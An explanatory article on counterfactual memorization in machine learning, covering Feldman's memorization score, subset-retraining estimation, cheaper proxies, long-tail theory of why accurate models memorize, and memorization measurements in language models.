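# Counterfactual memorization: measuring how much a model depends on single training examples

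## What does counterfactual memorization measure, and how is it estimated?

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a machine-learning model's performance on one training example depends on training on that example. It is how well models predict the example after training on it, minus how well they predict it after training on the same data without it. A large difference means that the rest of the data was not enough for models to predict the example well. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defined the measure for classifiers. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) made it possible to compute by training thousands of image models, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021. Researchers use it to study why accurate models fit even odd and mislabeled examples. It also bears on privacy, because a model that depends heavily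 on one person's record may reveal that the record was in its training data.

### The memorization score

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "bee". A training algorithm A builds h from a dataset S of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each an input with its label. For neural networks A involves chance: it starts from random internal weights and usually goes through the data in random order. Two runs on the same S therefore give slightly different classifiers, which may disagree about a hard photograph, and it makes sense to speak of the probability that a run gets a given example right. Feldman's memorization score for example i is

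mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ← A(S)] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h ← A(S∖i)]

where h ← A(S) stands for a classifier from a random run of A on S, and S∖i is S without example i.

A photograph of a bee that resembles dozens of others in the training data scores close to 0, because models classify it correctly whether or not they trained on it. A bee at a very unusual angle, or a wasp labeled "bee", may score close to 1, because models predict the recorded label only after training on that example. A score near 0 can also mean that models get the example wrong with or without training on it, so a low score doesn't prove that an example is easy. Feldman proposed calling a label memorized when its score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Feldman and Zhang later used 0.25.

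The score describes a training procedure and a dataset rather than a single trained network, so nobody can determine it by inspecting a finished model. It also measures only memorization of the label, so a high score does not mean that anyone could recover the photograph from the network.

The average score over the examples and over random draws of the dataset equals the expected generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on new data. The scores therefore split this gap into contributions from single examples. A training procedure that reaches 100% accuracy on its training data and 76% on new data has an average score of about 0.24.

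Counterfactual influence is the same difference measured on another example z = (x, y):

infl(A, S, i, z) = P[h(x) = y | h ← A(S)] − P[h(x) = y | h ← A(S∖i)]

If z is example i itself, the formula gives the memorization score, so memorization is an example's influence on itself. Feldman and Zhang measured the influence of training examples on test images to find out whether memorizing rare examples makes a model more accurate on new ones.

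### Estimating the score by subset retraining

The obvious method is leave-one-out, which trains many models on S and many on S∖i, then compares how often each group gets example i right. Each run yields only a right or a wrong answer on example i, so an estimate with standard deviation σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. The runs on S can be reused for every example, but each example needs its own runs on S∖i, so n examples take about n/σ² runs in total. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 50,000 training images, so σ = 0.1 would require about 5 million runs. Training one ResNet50, a common image network, on CIFAR-100 took about four hours on Feldman and Zhang's hardware. At that rate, all the runs would have occupied a single graphics processor for more than 2,000 years.

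Their alternative, subset retraining, has four steps:

1. Draw t random subsets of the training data, each with m of the n examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For every example, divide the t models into IN models, whose subset contained the example, and OUT models, whose subset did not.
4. Take the share of IN models that classify the example correctly and subtract the share of OUT models that do.

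The same collection of models can be used to score every example, which avoids training new models for each one. With m = 0.7n, each model is an IN model for 70% of the examples and an OUT model for the other 30%. Running these models on a test set also gives the influence of every training example on every test example, with no further training.

In an invented example with t = 2,000 and m = 0.7n, a given photograph has about 1,400 IN models and 600 OUT models. If 1,330 of the IN models and 150 of the OUT models classify it correctly, the estimated score is 1,330/1,400 − 150/600 = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Its standard error is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05/1,400 + 0.25 × 0.75/600, or about 0.02. Nearly all of that error comes from the OUT models, because there are fewer of them and their results vary more.

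Feldman and Zhang also proved a general bound. The expected squared error of the estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the smaller of m/n and 1 − m/n. The size of the dataset enters only through the ratio m/n, so a dataset ten times as large needs no more models, although each model takes longer to train. The exponential term covers the unlucky case in which too few subsets contain the example, or too few omit it. For t = 2,000 and p = 0.3 that term is negligible, and the bound allows a typical error of about 0.05; with 4,000 models it is about 0.035. Actual errors are usually smaller, as in the invented example, because the bound assumes more variable outcomes than most photographs produce. The proof also trains half the models on subsets of size m and half on subsets of size m − 1, so that the two sides of the comparison differ by exactly one example. In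 practice one example more or less in a subset of 35,000 makes no visible difference. Feldman and Zhang trained every model on m examples and used each for both sides.

A larger m brings the models closer to those trained on the full dataset but leaves fewer OUT models per example. Feldman and Zhang used m = 0.7n and trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They therefore estimated the average effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data, which is not quite the leave-one-out score. Their CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% test accuracy when trained on such subsets, against 75.9% when trained on the full dataset.

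The difference matters most for examples with few duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Suppose a photograph has one exact duplicate with the same label, and models classify it correctly only after training on at least one of the two copies. Its leave-one-out score is 0 because the other copy always remains in the training set. Under subset retraining, the other copy is missing for about 30% of the OUT models, so the score is about 0.3, above the threshold of 0.25.

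The estimates are reproducible. When Feldman and Zhang recomputed the CIFAR-100 memorization scores with fresh subsets, the results barely changed, and networks with other architectures gave similar scores as long as their accuracy was similar. Influence estimates are noisier because most are tiny and a cut-off tends to select values inflated by chance. Two separate batches of 2,000 models yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs of strongly linked training and test images, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other.

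### The consistency score

The accuracy of OUT models, one of the two terms in the memorization score, is also useful on its own. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to define the consistency score, or C-score. An example's C-score is the probability that a model classifies it correctly after training on a random set of other examples, averaged over training sets of different sizes. A model can easily recognize an ordinary chair after training on a small sample, but it may still misclassify a throne made of iron after training on a very large one.

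Computing it directly for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, would require training more than 2 trillion models. Jiang and colleagues therefore reused models as Feldman and Zhang did, training 2,000 models at each subset size from 10% to 90% of the data. Even this took too much compute for ImageNet, so they used only one subset size there, 70%.

When models fit their whole training set, the IN accuracy of every example is close to 1, so the memorization score is roughly one minus the held-out accuracy. In the invented example above, this approximation gives 0.75 instead of 0.70. It fails for examples that models do not fit. If IN models are right 40% of the time and OUT models 10% of the time, the memorization score is 0.30, while one minus the held-out accuracy is 0.90. The C-score also averages over training-set sizes, which further weakens its relationship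 to the memorization score. A photograph that models get right only after training on most of the data has a lower C-score than its held-out accuracy at the 70% size would suggest.

### Cheaper routes

Even subset retraining means training thousands of networks, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and kept the output of its penultimate layer, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before choosing a label. They then retrained only the final layer on 4,000 random subsets. This cut training time from about four hours per model to about 20 seconds, but it failed to reproduce the scores from full retraining. Only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining.

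The likely reason is that the example had already shaped the layers below the final one in this test's "OUT" models. Those layers placed it close to other images of its class, so a new final layer could label it correctly without having trained on it. Feldman and Zhang concluded that most memorization happens in the deeper representation and not in the last layer. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) also found evidence for this, using a different measure, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every ImageNet image an additional random label and trained a single linear layer to predict these labels from the internal representation of a network that was learning the real ones. The linear layer got about 70% of the random labels right when attached near the end of the network, and almost none when attached after the first layer. However,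 their measure doesn't involve retraining without the example, so it is not an estimate of the memorization score.

Jiang and colleagues distinguished an approximation, which a calculation ties to the quantity of interest, from a proxy, which only correlates with it. The alternatives in use today that need less computation are proxies. One intuitive proxy is an image's distance from others of its class, since a distant image should be hard to predict without training on it. Distance measured on raw pixels hardly works, with rank correlations with the C-score between −0.10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. Distances in the network's internal representation did better, but the ranking depended heavily on the choice of distance.

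Learning speed was a far better proxy. Jiang and colleagues recorded the probability that a network assigned to the correct label of each training image and averaged it from the start of training onward. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this average and the C-score reached about 0.9. The network learns an image early if it follows the same pattern as many others, because training on those images also improves the prediction for this one. It learns an exception later, because that requires training steps on the exception itself. The high correlation was not guaranteed, since learning speed describes images in the training set and the C-score describes images outside it. It also does not hold for every version of the idea. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) used the training step after which the prediction for an example stays correct. This proxy correlated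 only moderately with the original memorization score, though well with Feldman and Zhang's estimator.

Loss curvature is based on the idea that if a network has fitted an image whose label clashes with those of similar images, its loss should be low at that image and rise steeply around it. The loss is the penalty that training is designed to reduce, and it is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured curvature by adding a small random pattern to the pixels and computing how much the slope of the loss changed. They squared the size of the change and averaged it over several patterns and over the course of training. This method requires training only one network. The cosine similarity between its scores and those released by Feldman and Zhang was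 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores were proportional.

The released scores may account for part of the mismatch. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. These images did not stand out in the released scores. Garg and colleagues suspected that Feldman and Zhang had stopped training before the networks fitted everything, and that leaving out random subsets handles duplicates badly. A simpler reason is that a classifier gives pixel-identical images the same prediction, so when their labels differ, their IN accuracies cannot both be high.

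In *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024) proved an upper bound on an example's memorization score. Under assumptions about the stability of training and the smoothness of the loss, the score is at most the example's curvature in a model trained without it, divided by the largest possible loss L, plus an offset that is the same for all examples. This gives a reason to expect a roughly linear relation between memorization and curvature, but the bound is too loose to be of much use, so the evidence for using curvature comes mainly from the measurements. The offset includes the term (4n − 1)γ/L, where n is the number of training examples and γ bounds the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. Memorization scores never exceed 1, so with 50,000 examples the bound rules out no possible score unless γ/L is below about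 1/200,000.

Cumulative sample loss, the sum of an example's loss over all of training, is an even simpler proxy. An easy image adds little to its total after the first few passes through the data, while a hard one keeps adding more. Training computes these losses anyway, so the proxy needs almost no extra computation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Memorization Estimation* that it takes about a ten-thousandth of the computation of subset retraining and a fourteenth of that of curvature. They compared several proxies with the released scores, using cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. The table gives cosine similarity first; forgetting frequency is how often the model's prediction for an example goes from right to wrong during training.

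| Proxy | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorized | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.06 | 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.78 / 0.12 |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.15 |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.84 / 0.05 |
| Cumulative sample loss | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.21 |

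Cumulative sample loss performs well, but the two measures of agreement differ sharply among the most memorized examples. On ImageNet's top 50,000, the cosine similarity is 0.94 and the Pearson correlation is 0.21. The Pearson correlation is more trustworthy here because cosine similarity does not subtract the averages of the two lists, so any two lists of positive numbers look fairly similar. Even a list that repeats one positive number, and so ranks nothing, has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with a list of positive values whose standard deviation is half their mean. The most memorized examples all have high scores, so their list is close to constant. Cumulative loss can separate strongly memorized images from ordinary ones, but it is a poor guide to which of two strongly memorized images has the higher score. The supporting theorem also concerns averages over groups of examples.

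Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues propose a faster proxy in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*. They accumulate the slope of the loss with respect to the input, instead of the loss itself, and stop training early. They report using up to five orders of magnitude less computation than Feldman and Zhang's method.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied bird images in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. Networks learn to use the background before they learn to recognize the bird. Even a typical landbird therefore has a high loss early in training if it appears over water, and loss-based scores, including cumulative loss, largely reflect the background. The memorization score may well share some of this weakness, since OUT models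 that rely on the background would misclassify the same bird. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, showed that people who supply training data can manipulate both memorization scores and their leading proxies.

Curvature is also a limited proxy for memorization outside classification. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on small sets of faces and ImageNet photographs. Average curvature over the training images rose along with the share of generated images that were near-copies of training images. In the experiments on faces, the curvature on held-out images diverged from the curvature on training images when copying began to accelerate, which suggests a point at which to stop training. However,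 the curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it. For single images, Sule and colleagues used Feldman's comparison with log-likelihood in place of accuracy. The score is the expected log-probability density that a model assigns to an image after training on it, minus the expected log-probability density after training without it.

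## Why would an accurate model need to memorize?

Image classifiers typically fit 95–100% of their training data, even when their accuracy on new data is only 50–80%. Large datasets inevitably contain mislabeled photographs and outliers, so fitting them this closely can require memorization. Networks can even fit more than 90% of ImageNet's training labels when all of those labels are random. Memorization looks like a defect, because a network that labels a wasp "bee" only because it trained on that mistake has learned nothing about bees.

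Feldman argues that accurate models memorize because a learner cannot tell useless outliers from useful rare examples. If the data contains many rare kinds of example, a learner that fits both is more accurate than one that ignores both. Standard theory, by contrast, suggests that memorizing should not help. It bounds the error on new data by the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. Fitting one mislabeled photograph requires a more complex model and does nothing for new photographs, so a well-tuned training procedure should leave it unfitted. Some researchers have proved that certain methods can fit noise without losing accuracy, but in the settings they studied, other methods do equally well without fitting the noise, so these proofs don't explain why the most accurate classifiers memorize.

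### Subpopulations and singletons

Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples with the same label. The class "bird" might include one group of close-ups of robins and another of herons seen from behind. A few groups are common and many are rare, but the rare groups, known as the long tail, together make up a large share of the data. The learner is not given each group's frequency in advance, and it may be unable to label a group's members correctly until it has trained on one of them.

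In a training set of n examples, many groups are represented by a single example, called a singleton. If a singleton's group has a frequency of about 1/n, learning its label corrects the prediction for about one in n future examples, and the gains from many such singletons add up. If the group's frequency is closer to 1/n², learning the label gains practically nothing. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the two cases, because the group appears once in both.

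Suppose that half of all data comes from groups that each have frequency 1/n, and half from outlier groups that each have frequency 1/n². A training set of n examples then contains about 0.18n singletons (examples that are the only one from their group) from the more frequent groups and 0.5n from the outlier groups, so only about 27% of singletons are worth fitting. A learner given each group's frequency could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the frequencies, it must fit all the singletons or lose the benefit of the useful ones. Error bounds that ignore the frequencies are a poor guide here because they must hold even if every singleton is an outlier. A learner that minimizes such a bound therefore fits no singletons.

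### The cost of not fitting a singleton

In the simplest version of the model, each group is a single point that can appear repeatedly. There are N points. Each point's frequency is a random choice from a list of possible frequencies, rescaled so that all N add up to 1, and the correct labels come from a separate random draw. For every learning algorithm A, Feldman proved that

err(A) ≥ opt + τ₁ · E[number of singletons that A's classifier gets wrong]

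where err(A) is the expected error on new data and opt is the lowest expected error that any algorithm can achieve. The factor τ₁ is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

with α standing for the frequency of a point. A point with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula therefore averages the possible frequencies, weighting each by how likely it is to produce a singleton. In other words, τ₁ is the expected frequency of a point that has appeared once.

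The proof goes as follows:

1. Fix the training set. A classifier's error on new data is the total frequency of the points it labels incorrectly.
2. How often a point appears is evidence about its frequency but not about its label, and its label is no evidence about its frequency. Each point's expected contribution to the error is therefore the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, times the point's expected frequency.
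3. For a singleton, the expected frequency is τ₁. Its correct label is in the training data, so getting it wrong means failing to fit it.
4. For a point that is missing from the training set, no algorithm can do better than guess the most probable label.
5. The best algorithm therefore fits every training example and guesses in this way everywhere else. Any other algorithm loses at least τ₁ for each singleton it gets wrong.

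Failing to memorize singletons can add substantially to a model's error. In a Zipf distribution, a standard example of a long tail, the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With N = n = 50,000, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest group, and about 17% of the training examples are singletons. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gets a tenth of them right, so the increase is about 7 points over an optimal error of 15%. With two classes, it is about 4 points over an optimal error of 8.5%.

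The accuracy a model loses by not memorizing depends on the tail of the frequency distribution. If no groups have frequencies near 1/n, almost all singletons are outliers, and ignoring them barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. The loss also shrinks with more data. For ten classes and 5,000 Zipf-distributed groups, Feldman calculated that preventing any memorization score from exceeding 0.5 would reduce accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 training examples and 1.5 points with 50,000. If one dataset combines a minority with 10,000 examples and a majority with 50,000, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the minority. Strong regularization, model compression and differential privacy can all impose such limits.

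The theorem concerns fitting, which requires memorizing an example only when the rest of the data does not reveal its label. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model gets it wrong after training without it, minus the probability that a model gets it wrong after training with it. If OUT models get a singleton wrong 90% of the time, a training procedure can fit that singleton reliably only if the singleton's score is 0.9.

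### Assumptions and an early objection

The argument requires most labels to be correct. If some are wrong, the added error from not fitting a singleton falls from τ₁ to τ₁ times a margin, which is the probability that the singleton's recorded label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If those probabilities are 90% and 4%, for example, 86% of the added error remains. Fitting singletons therefore still reduces error on average, even though some of them are mislabeled. In a well-represented group, however, the other members reveal the correct label, and fitting a mislabeled example can do harm.

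The argument also requires a prediction for one member of a group to carry over to the others. Real photographs almost never recur exactly, so a programmer could make a classifier give wrong answers on its exact training images without affecting its accuracy on new ones. To account for this, Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting training examples by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how similarly the model treats a training example and a random member of its group. If the groups are far enough apart, the factor is 1 for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example. It is close to 1 for some linear classifiers on very high-dimensional data. There is no such proof for deep networks, only the observation that their last layers behave somewhat like these simpler methods.

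The theorem shows that failing to fit rare examples increases a model's error, but it doesn't guarantee that fitting them makes the model accurate. In *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues describe a case where it does. They placed one class in a single cluster and split the other into a common cluster and a rare one, with the first class between them. The linear classifier they analyzed cannot get its error much below half the rare cluster's share of its class, even if the clusters are far apart, so a share of 10% means an error of at least about 5%. A classifier that can fit three clusters gets close to zero error, though its advantage shrinks as the rare cluster's share does. However, a cluster with a fixed share of the data has many members in a large training set, so none of them needs a high memorization score. The result therefore supports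 fitting rare groups more than it supports depending on single examples.

In 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that some forms of regularization made networks much worse at fitting random labels while hardly affecting their accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replied that almost all of their regularized networks still fit the real training labels nearly perfectly, with test accuracy of at most 78%. Such a gap between training and test accuracy implies an average memorization score of about 0.2 or more, so these networks were still memorizing a great deal. The two exceptions, both methods that corrupted the input images, fit about 97% of the training labels. Only with these two methods did networks that fit random labels less well also have lower test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang added that fitting an entire dataset of random labels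 is much harder than memorizing part of a real one. The reply is convincing, but it shows only that the experiment did not refute the theory.

### The 2020 test on images

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory directly. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. Memorized images contribute more to accuracy on average than random ones, even though they include the mislabeled ones. But the difference is only 0.8 points, and removing a third of the dataset also eliminates entire groups with several members.

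If a memorized training image represents a rare group, removing it should lower accuracy on test images from that group. As a more specific test, Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Distinct test images | Share of test set | Test images with only one influential training image |
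|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on one training image, as one would expect if that image was the only example of its group. MNIST has few such pairs because its handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the influential training images, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, a drop that accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The influential images therefore helped almost only with the few test images they resembled.

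This is good evidence that some memorization improves accuracy, but near-duplicates inflate the effect. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which ended up in both the training and test sets because of how people assembled the datasets. Such pairs make up less than a fifth of the total but account for a larger share of the lost accuracy, because they have the largest influences. Most of the remaining pairs show similar objects in unrelated photographs, which is the case the theory is about.

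The test also doesn't show whether most memorized images are useful. More than 18,000 CIFAR-100 images had scores above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them appeared in a high-influence pair. The others may still be useful. A group with a frequency of 1/50,000 has on average only 0.2 members in a test set of 10,000 images, so a useful training image that is the only one from its group will usually have no counterpart there. The theory implies that many memorized examples are outliers, but this experiment cannot determine how many.

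### When memorizing rare data helps or harms

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that research on the long tail has not clearly distinguished between small classes, atypical examples within a class, and noise. The distinction matters because memorizing an atypical example can help a model with similar ones, while memorizing an error usually cannot.

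The effect of noise is visible in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Jiang and colleagues removed the training images with the lowest C-scores, which are the images that models were least likely to classify correctly without training on them. Test accuracy rose at first and fell only after they removed about 10,000 images. They explain that mislabeled images have the very lowest scores, followed by rare but correctly labeled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labeling errors, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones. The SVHN result fits the theory if many of the mislabeled images belong to well-represented groups, where the rest of the data reveals the error. It also shows that standard training memorizes more than accuracy requires.

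Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three text tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They measured memorization with an influence function rather than by retraining on subsets. An influence function estimates, from a single trained model, how the probability of an example's correct label would change if the example counted slightly less in training. The most memorized reviews were atypical. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. Removing the most memorized 30% of reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for a random 30%, and the other two tasks showed the same pattern. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for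 images because the influence function is only a proxy for retraining and most of the network's layers were kept fixed during training.

Memorized examples may also help with inputs that do not closely resemble any of them. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyzes a linear model in which each example combines a few features from a large set. Most of these features are rare, but few examples contain more than one rare feature. Once the model has learned the common features, it can therefore work out a rare feature's effect from a single example by subtracting the common features' effects. It can then make accurate predictions for combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training.

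Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each assigned a value and shown in only one training example. The test combinations each contained two of these characters. Networks that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 without weight decay and 2.87 with strong weight decay, which prevented them from fully fitting the training data. Weight decay also affects everything else a network learns, so memorization may not account for the whole difference. Networks that mixed the three images together from the first layer failed in both cases, with losses of about 23, so memorization helped only if the architecture could recombine what the network had learned. Zhou and colleagues note that memorization can do harm when a rare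 feature is mislabeled or happens to coincide with a misleading one.

In 2026, Becker and colleagues trained a network with and without a penalty designed to suppress memorization, using a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, and results for larger classes were mixed. This agrees with the theory's claim that memorization matters most where data is scarce. However, a class with dozens of images is much larger than a singleton, and the penalty may also have blocked ordinary learning of details that only a few images share.

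Removing hard examples can also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to memorization. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect prostate tumors in infrared images of tissue. Removing the hardest 5% of training images raised test accuracy by 2.36 points, but had little effect on networks trained on conventional images of stained tissue. Oh and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of misleading patterns shared by many images, and they found less memorization in the infrared networks than in the others. The evidence is tentative because they identified hard images with a mixture of proxies, and the 95% confidence interval for the infrared networks' accuracy was about 5 points either way.

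## What do language models memorize by this measure?

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Researchers usually test what it has memorized by seeing whether it reproduces its training data. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveys such tests. In a common version, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

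These tests mostly detect text that occurs many times in the training data, such as familiar phrases and template pages. A model can learn such text from any of its copies, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the model depends on any one document. Earlier studies tried to filter out common strings with rules of thumb. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) instead compared models that had trained on a document with models that had not (OUT models). If the text is common, the OUT models also predict it well, and the score is low.

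### From labels to tokens

Documents have no labels, so Zhang and colleagues replaced label accuracy with per-token accuracy. At each position in a document, the model gets the true text so far and predicts the most probable next token. Its accuracy M is the share of positions where that prediction is right. The memorization score of document x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

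where S is a random subset of the dataset and A(S) is a model trained on it. If IN models correctly predict 700 of a document's 1,000 tokens on average and OUT models 300, the score is 0.40. Averaging over tokens makes the score a poor detector of short secrets. A ten-token phone number in that document can add at most 0.01, even if IN models predict all of it and OUT models none.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three mostly English datasets: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and Wiki40B (Wikipedia). Each model had about 112 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each trained on a random 25% of its dataset's first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million), so a typical document had about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. Training ran for 60 epochs, or passes through the subset, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five.

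On RealNews, the models ended with a per-token accuracy of 47.6% on their own training documents and 31.1% on new ones. This gap implies an average memorization score of roughly 0.165, and C4 and Wiki40B had nearly the same gap.

### Which documents score high

Text that looks least like ordinary prose scored highest. In RealNews, an announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while a recipe with a long ingredient list and a text partly in Arabic each scored about 0.58. Reports of specific events came next. For example, an article about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Stock-option articles written from one template, with different companies and prices filled in, scored about 0.04.

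Differences between websites fit the same pattern. Scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and for a television listings site. Average scores were low for Reuters, the largest source in RealNews, and for a commentary site that often quotes other outlets, probably because the quoted passages also appear elsewhere in the data.

The hardest documents also had low scores. Many were badly formatted or in foreign languages, and even IN models predicted them poorly after 60 epochs. The highest-scoring documents were of intermediate difficulty, which models could learn but not work out from the rest of the data.

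Zhang and colleagues checked the rankings by computing them from separate groups of models. Agreement began to level off at 96 models per group. The ranking from 192 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, though the 192 were part of the 400, which raises the figure. Far fewer models can still give an unbiased estimate. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the memorization of private text, describes splitting the data at random into halves, training one model on each and comparing their log-likelihoods on a document. The estimate from a single pair is noisy because it depends on the particular split and on chance in training.

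### Near-duplicates

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate in the dataset. Among these, documents with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). Tests for reproduced text show the opposite trend, with more copies leading to more reproduction.

The negative correlation follows largely from the definition. If a document has ten near-duplicates and each subset contains a quarter of the data, the chance that an OUT model's subset contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. The other 94% of OUT models have trained on nearly the same text, so the score is low even if every model can reproduce the document.

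Removing near-duplicates from C4 barely changed the overall distribution of scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the original dataset with a version from which an earlier team had removed near-duplicates, about 3% of the documents. High-scoring documents were mostly unaffected because they had few near-duplicates. Many template pages differed just enough to avoid removal, including placeholder pages for former students of various high schools, which still scored between 0.02 and 0.04.

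### Tracing predictions to training documents

Counterfactual influence can show which training document helped a model predict another text. Zhang and colleagues measured the influence of RealNews training documents on articles in a separate validation set, using the models they had already trained. Most validation articles received almost no influence from any single document. The exceptions usually had an obvious explanation:

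| Training document and validation document | Memorization score of the training document | Influence on the validation document |
|---|---|---|
| One report on archaeologists in an Israeli cave, at two nearly identical web addresses | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| One report on a book by former Pope Benedict XVI, on two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two reports on the same ice hockey game, with much shared wording | 0.144 | 0.067 |
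| Two reports on a turkey recall, one far more detailed | 0.209 | 0.036 |

Training on the archaeology report raised accuracy on its copy as much as on the report itself. Training on one version of the papal story raised the share of correctly predicted tokens in the other by 12 percentage points. The influence was smaller where the two texts shared less wording, or where many similar training documents could have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues saw no noticeable relationship between the documents when the influence was below 0.02.

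A document generally needs a high memorization score to have much influence, but a high score does not guarantee it. The largest influence that a document had on any validation article dropped sharply for memorization scores above 0.4. Much of the text with such scores was of low quality, and learning the exact contents of a garbled table does not help a model predict other text. Other documents may contain useful information that was not relevant to any validation article, since the validation sets were much smaller than the training sets.

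Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on 24,576 articles generated by Grover-Mega, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on all of RealNews. The largest influences were about half the size of those on the validation articles. These figures measure how much training documents helped the small models predict Grover's articles, so they do not directly establish which documents Grover relied on.

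A related method predicts the combined effect of many training examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted a linear formula for each image they wanted to explain:

predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θⱼ over all examples j in the training subset

The output is the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Each weight θⱼ estimates how much including example j changes the margin. If examples enter the subsets independently, the best-fitting weights are the counterfactual influences on the margin. Ilyas and colleagues added a penalty that sets most weights to zero, because few training images should matter for any one prediction.

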